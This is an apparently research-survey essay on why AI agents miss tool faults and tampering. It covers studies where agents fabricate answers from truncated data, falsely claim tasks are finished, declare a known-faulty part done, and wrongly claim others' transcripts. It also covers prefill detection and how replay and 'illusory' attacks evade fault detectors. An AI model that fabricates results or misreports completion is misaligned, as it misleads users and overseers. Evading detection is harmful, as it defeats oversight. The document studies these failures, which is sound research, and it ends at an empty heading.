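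*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) reports experiments suggesting that agents look for more than error messages when deciding whether to accept a result. The test environment, RetryRealistic, gives agents a real file system with enforced permissions, working databases, a local web server and a restricted shell. Each of its 30 tasks has a known answer and a second way to reach it, and the software makes one chosen call fail in one of nine ways. Four models (two sizes of Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5) completed 2,100 runs with a fault. A separate model compared each final answer with the known answer and graded it as correct, an honest failure or a fabrication, meaning a wrong or unsupported value stated as fact.

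Agents got the right answer in 45.6 per cent of these runs and fabricated one in 17.3 per cent. The fabrication rate ranged from about 6 per cent for DeepSeek-V4 to 26 per cent for the smaller Llama, but the kind of fault mattered more than the model. Agents fabricated an answer in 38.3 per cent of runs where a call returned truncated data, but in only 15.3 per cent of runs where the operating system refused permission. Most of the runs with refused permission (78.1 per cent) ended in an honest failure. The figure for truncated data is probably too low, because in 84 of those 307 runs the call had returned nothing that the software could truncate.

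In one of these runs, the agent had to add up revenue that totaled $48,750. The read returned half the rows, in the usual format and with no error. The agent added them up and reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00". Its mistake was to say "all rows" without checking. "Fabrication" is a slightly misleading word for this, since the agent didn't make up a number. Redoing the sum would have given the same total, and because the fault was persistent, repeating the read would have returned truncated data again. The agent needed an independent figure to compare with, such as a line count from the shell.

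Kaynar and colleagues then kept the faulty call the same and varied only what it returned:

| What the faulty call returned | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A message that the data was unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

Agents handled empty results almost as well as explicit refusals, even though an empty result contains no error message. This is partly because an agent with no rows has nothing to add up. But agents also found the right answer more often after an empty result than after partial data, so they must have looked elsewhere. Agents therefore do respond to content, at least when it is obviously unusable. The smaller Llama was a partial exception, with a fabrication rate of 37 per cent after partial data and 33 per cent after a refusal.

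Kaynar and colleagues call the underlying failure "silent ingestion", meaning that the agent accepts faulty data when it first sees it, without retrying or flagging it, and bases its answer on that data. Adding an instruction to report missing data and never invent values cut fabrication from 15 to 6 per cent when a permission was refused. When data was truncated, the rate went from 38 to 40 per cent, because the instruction could not help agents that hadn't noticed the missing rows.

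A warning that tools may fail seems to work better. Such a warning helped Gemini 3.1 Pro in tests by Zhu and colleagues. The model could evidently detect many silent faults once it had a reason to look, which suggests that it had missed them more because it trusts tools by default than because it can't check them.

### Whether retrying protects agents

Kaynar and colleagues found that agents fabricated results less often in runs where they retried a failing call more. When the fault was persistent, 7.0 per cent of runs with three or more retries of a visibly failing call ended in fabrication, compared with 20.7 per cent of runs with one retry or none. This is the opposite of what we would expect if agents made things up because repeated retries left them short of steps.

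The figures show that agents rarely recheck data that arrives without an error. In 554 of the 609 runs where a call returned truncated or malformed data, the agent repeated that call at most once, and 27.8 per cent of those runs ended in fabrication. This does not establish that retrying reduces fabrication. A call that returns truncated data never visibly fails, so those runs fall into the low-retry group whatever the agent does. When the tool refused access, fabrication stayed between 11 and 15 per cent however often the agent retried.

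Agents also tend to recognise their own mistakes early, if they recognise them at all. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, annotated 1,403 errors in recorded runs on websites and desktop software, such as typing a departure airport into the browser's address bar. Agents recovered from 725 of them without help. Where recognition was visible, it usually came about one step after the error, though the correction could take much longer. These timings cover only errors the agents later fixed, so they don't show how often an agent recognised a problem late and never solved it.

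### Solutions left in plain sight

Agents also ignore useful information they weren't looking for. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) placed complete solutions inside the environments of three benchmarks: Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Verified (bugs from real software projects) and AppWorld (everyday tasks in simulated apps). In the first two, the solution was a file called *solution.sh* in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, it was a command described in the help text as returning the complete solution to the task.

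On Terminal-Bench, the agents saw the solution in about 80 per cent of runs but opened or ran it in only 37 to 50 per cent. On SWE-Bench, they used it in 6 to 17 per cent of runs. The gap was widest in AppWorld, where they saw the help text in over 90 per cent of runs but used the command in at most 6.3 per cent. Giving the file a name that told agents to read it first did not increase its use.

Engländer and colleagues say the agents lack "environmental curiosity", the ability to recognise and investigate relevant observations they did not expect. But an agent might also leave a planted solution alone because using it would be cheating or because it looks like a trap, and developers might well want that restraint.

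To test this, they had a language model, GLM-4.7, read the agents' reasoning for three turns after each sighting, in runs where the agent saw the solution but never used it. It found no case where the agent suspected a trap, and in at most 4.9 per cent of these runs the agent said it preferred its own approach. On SWE-Bench, over 96 per cent of these runs contained no mention of the solution. This is decent evidence that the agents weren't openly reasoning their way to restraint, but an agent that silently decided to leave the file alone would look the same as one that overlooked it. On Terminal-Bench, one of the two models mentioned the solution without planning to do anything about it in 44.6 per cent of these runs, which fits either explanation.

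Restraint is a poor explanation on Terminal-Bench. The instructions required agents to investigate every file they discovered before starting the task, and merely reading the solution file counted as using it, so an agent that skipped the file was disobeying its instructions. Restraint is most plausible on AppWorld, the benchmark with the largest gap, because its prompt had no such instruction and using the solution meant asking outright for the answer.

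Asking agents, when they first saw the file, whether anything they had observed might be relevant raised the file's use on Terminal-Bench from 37 to 53 per cent. Telling them from the start to run the file raised it to 95 per cent. These prompts direct agents' attention to the file, but they may also suggest that using it is allowed, so the results can't show whether agents had missed its relevance or thought they weren't allowed to use it.

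Even if restraint played no part, an agent's failure to use a solution is only indirect evidence about how it handles mismatches. The solution file could have helped the agent, but it didn't contradict anything the agent had already done, as a missing folder would.

### Tool habits and training data

Engländer and colleagues also tested whether the available tools affect how agents explore their environment. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b used the SWE-Bench solution in 17.4 per cent of runs when it had only a shell, and in 11.3 per cent when it also had a dedicated file editor. Adding the editor lowered the rate in all four combinations of model and harness they tried. They conjecture that the editor triggers a learned routine in which the agent starts editing without first examining its environment. One of the two models had not encountered this editor during fine-tuning, so any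 such habit in that model must come from earlier training.

However, the editor also raised success rates, and an agent that is making good progress has less reason to open a stray file. The experiment doesn't separate this explanation from habit.

To test the effect of training data, the researchers fine-tuned one model on successful runs from different sources and tested each version with planted solutions in place. On AppWorld, the version trained on AppWorld tasks solved 44.2 per cent of tasks at the first attempt, compared with 34.5 per cent for a version trained on a broader range of terminal tasks. The AppWorld-trained version also used the planted solution less often, in 3.7 per cent of runs compared with 6.3 per cent. Specialised training had the opposite effect on SWE-Bench, where the version trained on software tasks used the planted solution more often than the one trained on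 terminal tasks.

Engländer and colleagues suggest that agents learn from expert runs in which the environment never contradicts the expert. The agents then learn to fetch the information they expect and act on it, but get no practice at revising their expectations. The team's own method for preparing training data shows how this could happen. They generated five runs for each task and kept only the shortest successful one. Checking the result of a command makes a run longer, so this rule tends to discard runs that contain checks.

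They also tried three kinds of fine-tuning to correct the problem, including one with runs where files disappeared partway through and later came back. None of them made the model use the planted solutions more often. So adding some broken environments to the training data may not be enough, although the use of planted solutions is a rough measure of what such training is meant to teach.

### The pull towards completion

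In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Laksh Advani uses the term false success for when an agent claims without grounds that it has finished a task, even though no tool has misled it. In AppWorld, agents that falsely claimed success typically ran a series of commands that only read data, then reported that they had finished. Agents that admitted failure typically repeated commands that were meant to change something. On the easiest tasks, the agents that falsely claimed success seem to have stopped early, since they had made 23 calls on average, compared with 37 for those that admitted failure.

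Agents falsely claimed success in nearly half of all failures in simulated airline and retail customer service, but in only 3 per cent of failures in telecom support, where the simulated customer could also check the state of the system. An independent check may discourage false claims, but Advani studied only one such domain, with 15 cases, and it also differed from the others in other ways.

Models with no task of their own to finish make a similar mistake, so an inclination to finish can't fully explain it. Advani had five models read the customer service transcripts and judge whether the agent had succeeded. The best scored 0.64 at telling false successes from real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Confident closing messages misled the models, and giving them the full task specification did not help.

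*Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026) gives clearer evidence about premature claims. The researchers asked four models to write computer-aided design code for mechanical parts, such as a flange with a ring of bolt holes, and measured the results with geometry software. When the models had one attempt and no measurements, they claimed completion in 153 of 156 cases. In 22 cases (14.1 per cent), the part was valid but failed at least one requirement.

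In a second version, the models received measurements of each draft and could revise it. The harness accepted a claim of completion only after the model had seen measurements of its final code. The number of wrong parts that the models declared complete fell to 5 of 156 (3.2 per cent). A further test examined whether the measurements or the rule caused the drop. It provided the same measurements but let the models claim completion for unmeasured code. The number of wrong parts declared complete rose to 14, and the share of completion claims that were correct fell from 96.0 to 67.6 per cent.

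The rule therefore seems to matter at least as much as the information, though the difference between 5 and 14 is not quite statistically significant by itself. One model showed the opposite pattern, and two of the four models ran the comparison three months after the original test. Many of the errors came from an L-shaped bracket with an ambiguous specification. Excluding that bracket, 16 of 144 parts were wrong with single attempts and 2 of 144 with the rule.

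In one of the five remaining errors, the agent noticed a fault and finished anyway. DeepSeek-V3.2 had to make a bushing, a hollow cylinder, with a hole 30 mm long, but the measurements showed that the hole stopped at 15 mm. The model wrote in its final reply that the hole was half the required length, yet still declared the part done, with a stated confidence of 0.60.

Prompts may add to this tendency. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), a study of agents with deliberately broken tools, used the default prompt of a popular agent framework, which includes "Don't give up!" The prompts in the planted-solution experiments included the instruction "GET THINGS DONE". Wording like this could plausibly push an agent to give an answer when it should stop, though neither example is evidence that it does.

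### Does reasoning help?

Kaynar and colleagues reran their tests without chain-of-thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Fabrication rose from 17.3 to 25.6 per cent overall, and it rose for every model and every kind of fault. When data was truncated, it rose from 38 to 52 per cent. The share of correct answers stayed the same, so the additional fabrications replaced honest failures. Reasoning apparently helped agents admit failure more than it helped them recover.

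Kraishan's reasoning models, however, noticed faults less often than their instruct counterparts. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies compared different things. Kaynar and colleagues compared some written reasoning with none. Kraishan's prompt told all the models to work step by step, and the instruct models could write out their thoughts between calls, so that study compared ordinary reasoning with a longer, specially trained kind. Kaynar and colleagues graded the final answer, whereas Kraishan graded what the agent said just after the fault. Some reasoning could well prevent many fabrications even if much more of it adds no further benefit.

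Other results on reasoning are also mixed. A larger reasoning budget raised gpt-oss-120b's use of planted solutions on Terminal-Bench from 11 to 37 per cent, but its use of them in AppWorld stayed near zero at every budget. In *Outcome Monitors* (2026), a study of explicit fault signals, neither extended reasoning nor a prompt about possible faults was a substitute for telling the agent that a fault had occurred. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), four models failed to distinguish sources with impossible statistics from sources with valid ones, whether reasoning was on or off. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) links stronger reasoning to more tool hallucination, in which a model invents tools or their use.

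How a model uses its reasoning probably matters more than how much it reasons. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model, had the highest rate of false success among the eight models in Advani's customer service data, at 79 per cent of its failures. In its reasoning, it argued that the action should have worked and then moved on to informing the customer, without checking the state of the environment. In RetryRealistic, by contrast, reasoning gave agents an opportunity to remark that a result looked incomplete before they used it. A cleaner test would vary a single model's reasoning budget and count how often it runs an effect check after a silent fault, since that count does not depend on what the model says.

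## Whether a model can tell which actions were its own

To check the effect of a command, an agent needs a reliable record of that command. If the record is wrong, the agent can observe the environment accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion. It may search for a file it never tried to create, or mistake its own change for someone else's.

### Copies of motor commands

When a person moves their eyes, the image on the retina shifts much as it would if the room had moved, yet the room seems to stay still. The receptors in the eye can't distinguish the two cases. According to *A History of Corollary Discharge* (Fukutomi and Carlson, 2020), the nervous system distinguishes them using an internal copy of the motor command, called an efference copy or, more broadly, a corollary discharge. Biologists call sensory input caused by an animal's own movement reafference, and input caused by changes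 outside the animal exafference.

Von Holst and Mittelstaedt demonstrated the idea in 1950 with flies. A fly inside a rotating striped cylinder reflexively turns with the stripes to keep its view steady. When the fly turns on its own in a still cylinder, the stripes cross its eyes in much the same way, but the reflex does not appear. To test whether the fly simply switches the reflex off while it moves, the researchers rotated a fly's head by 180 degrees, which reversed the visual motion. Once this fly began to turn, it kept circling.

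A fly that had switched off the reflex would not have been affected by the reversal. The result suggests that the fly subtracts the motion it expects from the motion it sees. In the simplest version, a normal fly that expects motion *e* also sees *e*, which leaves *e* − *e* = 0 and nothing to correct. The fly with the rotated head sees −*e*, which leaves −*e* − *e* = −2*e*, and trying to correct this makes it turn further.

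The copy also carries detail about the expected result. *A primer on corollary discharges* (Whitford and Ford, 2026) describes experiments in which people repeatedly say "ah" while researchers record their brain activity. The auditory cortex responds less to the person's own voice than to a later recording of it, but this reduction disappears if the researchers distort the voice as the person speaks. The reduction is weaker in people with schizophrenia, and a faulty copy may help explain why some of them attribute their own actions to an outside agent.

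### Learning by doing nothing

An animal or robot always senses the effects of its own actions mixed with outside changes, so it is not obvious how it could learn to predict those effects alone. Wilkins and Stathis (2023), in *Disentangling Reafferent Effects by Doing Nothing*, give the example of a robot that learned to walk on flat ground. Its predictions of its own movements included the pull of gravity, which its actions don't cause, so it would lose its balance on Mars.

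Their solution is to let the agent sometimes do nothing, which gives it a baseline. If *x* is the current observation, X′ the next one, *a* an action and ∅ the action of doing nothing, then the agent's own effect is

δ(*a* | *x*) = E[X′(*a*) | *x*] − E[X′(∅) | *x*],

where E stands for the expected value. In words, the effect of an action is the difference between what the agent would observe after acting and what it would observe after doing nothing.

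Researchers trained a neural network *f*(*x*, *a*) to predict the total change after each action. Its prediction for doing nothing, *f*(*x*, ∅), estimates the outside change, and *f*(*x*, *a*) − *f*(*x*, ∅) estimates the agent's own effect. Training only checks the sum of these two parts, *f*(*x*, *a*). The network can separate them because the agent did nothing on some steps, when all the change came from outside, and the network extrapolates from those steps to the others.

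The method correctly treated gravity as an outside influence in a simulation where the agent balances a pole on a cart. In the video game Freeway, it separated the movement of the agent's chicken from that of the cars. It also worked in a 3D scene where the agent turned one way while its platform turned the other, so that the two effects largely cancelled out in the image. (The platform's colour indicated which way it would turn next, which made this easier.)

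A software agent could do something similar by reading a page twice without acting in between, to see what changes by itself. But Wilkins and Stathis assume that outside changes are the same whatever the agent does. If a colleague reverses an agent's edit because they disagree with it, their method would count the reversal as an effect of the edit. The method also estimates what an action does on average, so a single failed command would appear only as a prediction error.

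### Recognising inserted text

A language model's only record of its commands is text in the same transcript as its observations, and whoever runs the harness can edit both. The model also computes internal activations (numerical states) for each piece of text and can consult them later, but it does this for inserted text too. At best, these activations can show what the model was inclined to write at some point, which is weaker evidence than a record of what it wrote.

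In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell when someone has edited their side of a conversation. They wrote 1,527 harmless questions with two options, such as indie games or blockbuster games, and kept those on which a model chose the same option across seven rewordings. They then inserted text arguing for one of the options into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer, or a complete earlier turn.

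A model detected an insertion if it answered "not me" when asked afterwards whether it had written all of its side of the conversation. It resisted an insertion if it abandoned the position in the inserted text, whether or not it recognised that the text wasn't its own. When the text opposed its preference, Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9 and 35 per cent of insertions, and it never said "not me" about a conversation with no inserted text.

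| Where the text was inserted | Detected | Detected when the text imitated Opus's own answers | Cue Opus cited most often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 6% | Unusual structure (97%) |
| Start of the answer | 35% | 0% | Unfamiliar voice (77%) |
| Earlier turn | 9% | 0% | Unfamiliar voice (69%) |

Under the strongest prompting, which raised the possibility of tampering and let Opus reason before answering, it detected 95 per cent of insertions into its reasoning. This figure is less impressive than it sounds because the insertions were in an unusual format. The provider doesn't allow insertions into Opus's hidden reasoning, so Wang and colleagues put a visible block of reasoning into the answer instead. Opus rarely writes such a block for a casual question, and it mentioned this in nearly all of its explanations. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but other tests also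 suggest that Opus relied on style. The odds of detection were nearly five times as high when another model rephrased the inserted text, and Opus detected almost no insertions that imitated its own answers.

Opus's resistance depended much more on what the inserted text argued for than on its phrasing, which had little effect. The odds that Opus would resist were about 32 times as high when the text opposed its preference as when it agreed. In another test, with questions about ethics and AI safety, resistance to inserted reasoning rose from 49 to 87 per cent, but detection fell almost to chance. Opus tended to correct the inserted answer as if it were its own mistake. For example, after rejecting an inserted claim that it was wrong to wake a niece for school, it wrote, "My first response was overthinking it to an absurd degree."

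Some models missed even absurd changes of style. When the inserted text was in pirate dialect, Opus flagged 93 per cent of cases, Qwen3-Coder flagged 0.1 per cent, and DeepSeek V3 flagged none.

### Whose transcript is it?

Agent transcripts are longer and contain more clues, including tool calls, test results and traces of the harness. Wang and colleagues first used transcripts of agents that had done something seriously wrong, such as stealing a model's weights. Opus 4.5 said that 88 per cent of them were not its own. But the researchers had no comparable transcripts that Opus had written itself, so they couldn't tell from this figure whether it was recognising another model's work or denying bad behaviour.

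They therefore had six models attempt 50 software tasks from SWE-bench, and asked each model whether it had written a given transcript. The results below are balanced accuracy, which is the average of two shares: the share of its own transcripts that a model said it had written, and the share of other transcripts that it said it had not written. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50 per cent. The Claude models did not have to tell their own transcripts from those of other Claude models.

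| Model | No mention of insertion | Basic question | Asked to reason first | Detailed explanation of prefills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.7% | 80.0% | 52.2% | 76.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.7% | 54.3% | 78.0% | 86.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3% | 71.0% | 81.3% | 67.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.2% | 41.0% | 55.0% | 58.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.0% | 56.9% | 49.2% | 46.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 51.2% | 52.0% | 48.8% | 48.0% |

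On ordinary chats, the ranking was nearly reversed. Opus 4.5 was close to chance with every wording, while GPT-5.2 reached 74 per cent with the basic question. If a model had a stable sense of which actions were its own, its accuracy should not depend this much on the wording of the question or the type of transcript.

GPT-5.2 and the Gemini model were also more likely to claim a transcript as their own if the task had succeeded. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro read a transcript by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that ended with passing tests, claimed it, and added, "I remember the whole thinking process." This bias is a particular problem for detecting mismatches, because an agent that attributes failures to someone else will tend to misjudge the actions it most needs to examine.

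Claude Opus 4.6 made the opposite mistake, answering "not me" to almost every SWE-bench transcript, including most of its own successful ones. This must depend on the wording, because with the detailed explanation its balanced accuracy was 86.3 per cent, which requires correctly identifying at least 72.6 per cent of its own transcripts.

Some of the apparent recognition came from a quirk of the test software. When the software reloaded a saved transcript, it could add a tag of encoded data to messages from GPT-5.2. The researchers' viewer did not show these tags, but the models received them. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited the tags as evidence when it correctly said that it had not written the messages. Keeping the tags instead of removing them shifted its attribution rate by 24 percentage points on chats, and by 8.5 points in the opposite direction on SWE-bench.

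In a separate test, 14 models saw the same 198 conversations, with one turn either left alone or replaced. When asked only to continue the conversation, each model mentioned tampering in less than 1 per cent of cases. One conversation about a Holocaust denier contained a turn about the software library LangChain. Claude Sonnet 4 put the probability of tampering at 100 per cent when asked, but when told to continue, it carried on as if the turn weren't there. Evidently, an agent may be able to spot a foreign turn and still never use that ability during a task.

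### Evidence of more than style

These tests don't show whether models consult anything beyond the visible text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that provides better evidence. Claude models read a sentence and had to say what word came to mind. The researchers forced the answer to be an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. The model typically said it was an accident.

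The experiment then added a pattern representing "bread" to the model's activations from before the forced answer. The pattern was the model's activations when it was asked to talk about bread, minus its average activations for other words. With this change, Claude Opus 4.1 often accepted "bread" as intentional and invented a reason why the word had come to mind. Adding the pattern after the forced answer did not have a similar effect.

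The visible text was the same in both cases, so style can't explain the change. The model's answer must have depended partly on its earlier activations, which roughly represent what it was about to say. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1, but Lindsey describes such abilities as highly unreliable. The test used single words and an artificial intervention, so it shows that models can make this kind of check, but not how often they do.

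Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found something similar in an open model, Llama-3.1-70B. They asked it to name and discuss a food, then say whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. Without altering any text, they replaced the activations stored for the user's question with those from a question specifically about haggis. This could make the model wrongly report that its own freely chosen answer was a prefill. When the answer did begin with a prefill about haggis, the same replacement made the model stop reporting the prefill. They could change the model's verdict for all eight topics they tried in the first test and all five in the second.

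In both experiments, the model compares its output with an earlier intention, which is fairly close to how an animal uses a command copy. Like the fly with its head reversed, the model makes systematic errors when the output and the intention don't match. But the model's "copy" represents what it was likely to write and doesn't record whether it wrote it. The model could therefore mistake a plausible forgery for its own work, or an unlikely choice of its own for someone else's.

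Models also recognise their own text in a way they don't necessarily report. Entropy, H = −Σ *p* log *p*, measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, where *p* is the probability of each possible token. In the largest models that Asvin G. and Lindsey tested, entropy was 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower when a model read its own answers than when it read other models' answers to the same prompts. The smallest models showed no such gap. The gap seems to depend partly on how surprising each token is to the model, but the explicit verdict about prefills used different internal signals. A model might therefore react differently to text it didn't write without being able to say that it didn't write it.

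Neither experiment involved agents. Recognition is probably harder with commands, because a short command has little style to recognise and many models would write *mkdir reports* the same way. An agent's transcript also alternates between its own text and large amounts of tool output, and Asvin G. and Lindsey do not know how recognition works under those conditions.

### A clean history over an uncorrected error

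Developers often edit transcripts to shorten long histories, repair failed steps, or hand a task from one model to another. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when such an edit hides a mistake that is still present in the environment.

They first used a benchmark in which the agent fills in a plan, such as a week of meals and venues. They froze 319 runs after the agent had entered a wrong value, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue from different versions of the transcript. The environment was the same for every version. They measured recovery as the share of the next few unfinished entries that the model got right.

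With the original transcript, the agent recovered from its mistake 50 per cent of the time. A note that named the mistake and gave the correct value raised this to 66 per cent, while a note with no useful content left it at 51 per cent. When the researchers instead rewrote the mistaken call so that the agent appeared to have entered the correct value, recovery fell to 44 per cent, even though the transcript now contained the right answer. The original command was wrong but had worked, so the rewriting created the mismatch between the transcript and the world.

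The rewritten entry looked finished, so the model had no reason to revisit it. This can explain at most part of the loss, because most of it came from other entries. The comparison between the two edits is also imperfect. The helpful note came from the user, while the false record appeared as the agent's own action, and models may simply attend more to users.

A second experiment used AppWorld, the set of simulated apps in which agents also ignored planted solutions. The researchers froze 65 tasks just after a successful write. They then separately varied whether the transcript reported success or failure, and whether the write was really present in the database. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 completed the following shares of tasks:

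| | Transcript reports success | Transcript reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Write is absent | 28.5% | 45.4% |
| Write is present | 48.8% | 38.5% |

A false report of success lowered completion by 17 points and a true one raised it by 10, a difference of 27 points. The difference was significantly positive for six of the eight models at the study's stricter statistical threshold and for seven at the usual one.

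The top left cell tests a write that reports success but does nothing. The models sent the request again in 53 per cent of these runs, compared with 10 per cent when the write had taken effect, so they often responded to the state of the database rather than the false report. But they completed far fewer tasks than when the report was true. In tasks where the write had added a database row, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51 per cent of runs after a false report of failure, compared with 4 per cent after a true report of success. The failure message stated that no data had changed, which may have encouraged this.

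Pakhomov and colleagues tested single edits of their own design, so the size of the effect in a real system that shortens histories is unknown. Still, GPT-5.5 produced all the AppWorld transcripts, and false records also misled other models that continued its work. When a model judges whether a command took effect, having an accurate record seems to matter more than knowing who wrote it. A harness should therefore leave a failed step visible in the transcript unless it corrects the failure in the environment.

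## Deliberate tampering and the limits of detection

Accidental faults often leave traces, such as an empty folder or a total that doesn't add up, because nobody has tried to hide them. An attacker who controls a tool, or the software between the agent and the tool, can remove those traces and give the agent whatever report will stop it from looking further.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was malicious software that attacked the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), an analysis of the code, shows that Stuxnet contained two separate attacks. The usual account merges them into one, in which the software changed the centrifuges' speed while operators watched recordings of normal readings.

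The earlier attack interfered with valves to raise the gas pressure. *Stuxnet 0.5*, a study of that version by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues for the security company Symantec, found that the malware waited for the plant to settle and then stored 21 snapshots of the plant's signals, taken one second apart. During the attack, it replayed them in a loop. The plant's control program kept running on these false inputs, but its commands had no effect. In the notation used earlier, the executed action *a* differed from the command *c*, and the observation *o* described an old state.

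The later attack, from 2009, did change the speeds, but it used no recording. It suspended the control program, so any display that read from that program's memory would have kept showing the last normal speed. A frozen number looked right because rotor speed is normally constant, whereas pressure fluctuates, so a convincing forgery of it needed real data. An agent's exit code is more like the rotor speed, since it is nearly always zero and forging it takes no skill.

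Langner points out that staff could have heard the speed attack, even though the attackers controlled the data. The attack slowed the centrifuges from 63,000 revolutions per minute to 120 and brought them back up, which anyone in the hall without a protective headset would have noticed.

### Subtracting the expected reading

Control engineers detect faults much as the fly in von Holst and Mittelstaedt's experiment steadies its view, by subtracting what they expect from what they observe. A program predicts each sensor reading from a model of the plant and the commands it has sent. The difference is called the residual:

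*z*ₖ = *y*ₖ − *ŷ*ₖ,

where *y*ₖ is the reading at step *k* and *ŷ*ₖ is the prediction. Noise makes some residual inevitable, so the program needs a rule for how much is too much. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues, in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, describe the common chi-squared detector, which adds up recent squared residuals. With a single sensor whose residuals normally have variance σ², it computes

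*g*ₖ = Σ *z*ₜ² / σ²

over the last *N* steps and raises an alarm when *g*ₖ exceeds a threshold. In normal operation *g*ₖ averages *N*. A lower threshold catches more faults and also raises more false alarms.

Replayed readings can pass this test because the program corrects its estimate of the plant's state after every reading. When a replay starts, the recording may briefly disagree with the prediction, but the program then adjusts to the recording and the residuals shrink to their normal size. The recording came from a healthy plant, so even its noise has the right statistics. *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) concludes that the detector works only in systems where the initial disagreement grows until it sets off the alarm.

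### A secret signal in the command

The engineers Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a remedy called physical watermarking. The controller adds a small random signal to every command:

*u*ₖ = *u*\*ₖ + Δ*u*ₖ, with Δ*u*ₖ ~ N(0, *W*).

Here *u*\*ₖ is the command the controller would otherwise send, and Δ*u*ₖ is a random number with mean zero and variance *W* that the attacker cannot see. The real plant responds to the latest random numbers, but a recording contains the response to old ones.

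In a simplified case, the watermark changes the reading by *b*Δ*u*ₖ and the sensor adds noise with variance σ². The prediction includes the watermark's effect, so with a live reading the residual is only the noise. With a recording from *t* steps earlier, the residual is the noise plus *b*(Δ*u*ₖ₋ₜ − Δ*u*ₖ), and its variance is σ² + 2*b*²*W*. If *b*, σ and *W* are all 1, the average of *g*ₖ triples from *N* to 3*N*.

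Watermarking makes the plant run slightly worse because the controller deliberately sends imperfect commands. In one simulation of four linked water tanks, Weerakkody and colleagues accepted a 30 per cent higher control cost, with a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. In *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems*, Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli (2014) look for the signal that gives the best chance of detection for a given loss of performance. Software agents usually lose less performance, since adding a line to a scratch file disturbs nothing.

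Watermarking depends on keeping the signal secret. Satchidanandan and Kumar, in *Secure Control of Networked Cyber-Physical Systems*, find that an attacker who controls a sensor but doesn't know the signal cannot distort the readings much without being detected. An attacker who can read the commands is much better placed to avoid detection. Watermarking also fails against some attackers who know the plant's dynamics well enough to keep their interference from showing up in the residuals, whatever commands the controller sends.

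### When no test can work

The limit behind these cases takes two premises:

1. A test for tampering uses only the agent's observations and its own actions.
2. Whatever the agent does, the tampered environment produces each possible observation with the same probability as the normal one.

The test therefore raises an alarm equally often in both environments. Let *h* be a complete history of actions and observations, P(*h*) its probability, and *T*(*h*) the probability that the test raises an alarm given *h*. The overall alarm rate is Σ P(*h*)*T*(*h*). By the second premise, P(*h*) is the same with and without tampering, so the sum is also the same, and the detection rate equals the false alarm rate. This holds for every *T*, including that of a more intelligent agent.

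Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) developed this idea for agents trained by reinforcement learning in *Illusory Attacks*. They measure the difference between the distributions of normal and tampered histories by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the two are identical. A perfect illusory attack alters observations while keeping the divergence at zero, and an ε-illusory attack keeps it at or below ε. By Pinsker's inequality, the detection rate can then exceed the false alarm rate by at most √(ε/2). With ε = 0.02, this limit is 10 percentage points over the whole history.

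Their simplest example has two starting states, which occur with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. The agent sees the state and picks the matching action. An adversary who always reports the wrong state reduces the agent's expected reward from 1 to 0, but the agent then sees the rarer state two-thirds of the time, which makes the attack detectable over repeated runs. To stay hidden, the adversary lies every time in the first state and half the time in the second. The agent then sees the second state with probability 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3, the same as without an attack. Its expected reward is 1/6 (the two states give different rewards), so the hidden attack does only slightly less damage than the detectable one.

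They also attacked agents in four simulated control tasks. They tuned an automatic detector to flag about 3 per cent of normal runs, and compared a standard attack with an ε-illusory one that could change observations by the same amount:

| Task | Reward, no attack | Standard attack: reward (detected) | ε-illusory attack: reward (detected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) |
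| CartPole | 500 | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) |
| Hopper | 958 | −762 (96%) | −261 (1.6%) |

The illusory attack did less damage than the standard attack, but the detector flagged it about as rarely as it flagged normal runs. Ten people who watched short clips of two of the tasks were no better at detecting it. They called 34 per cent of normal clips suspicious, 32 per cent of clips with an illusory attack, and 81 per cent of clips with the standard attack.

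Franzmeyer and colleagues also built perfect illusory attacks, which show the agent a mirror image of its true starting position and then simulate how that false world would respond to each of its actions. The agent's observations therefore stay consistent with its actions. A watermark would not help, because it would show up in the simulation too.

Such an attack requires the adversary to simulate everything the agent might look at. That is feasible when the environment is just a pole on a cart. For an agent with broad access, the adversary would have to fake the file, its timestamps, its version history, the website that reads from it, and a colleague's answers to questions about it. The second premise is most realistic when the agent has only one tool and no other way to observe its environment.

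### Reading back a random token

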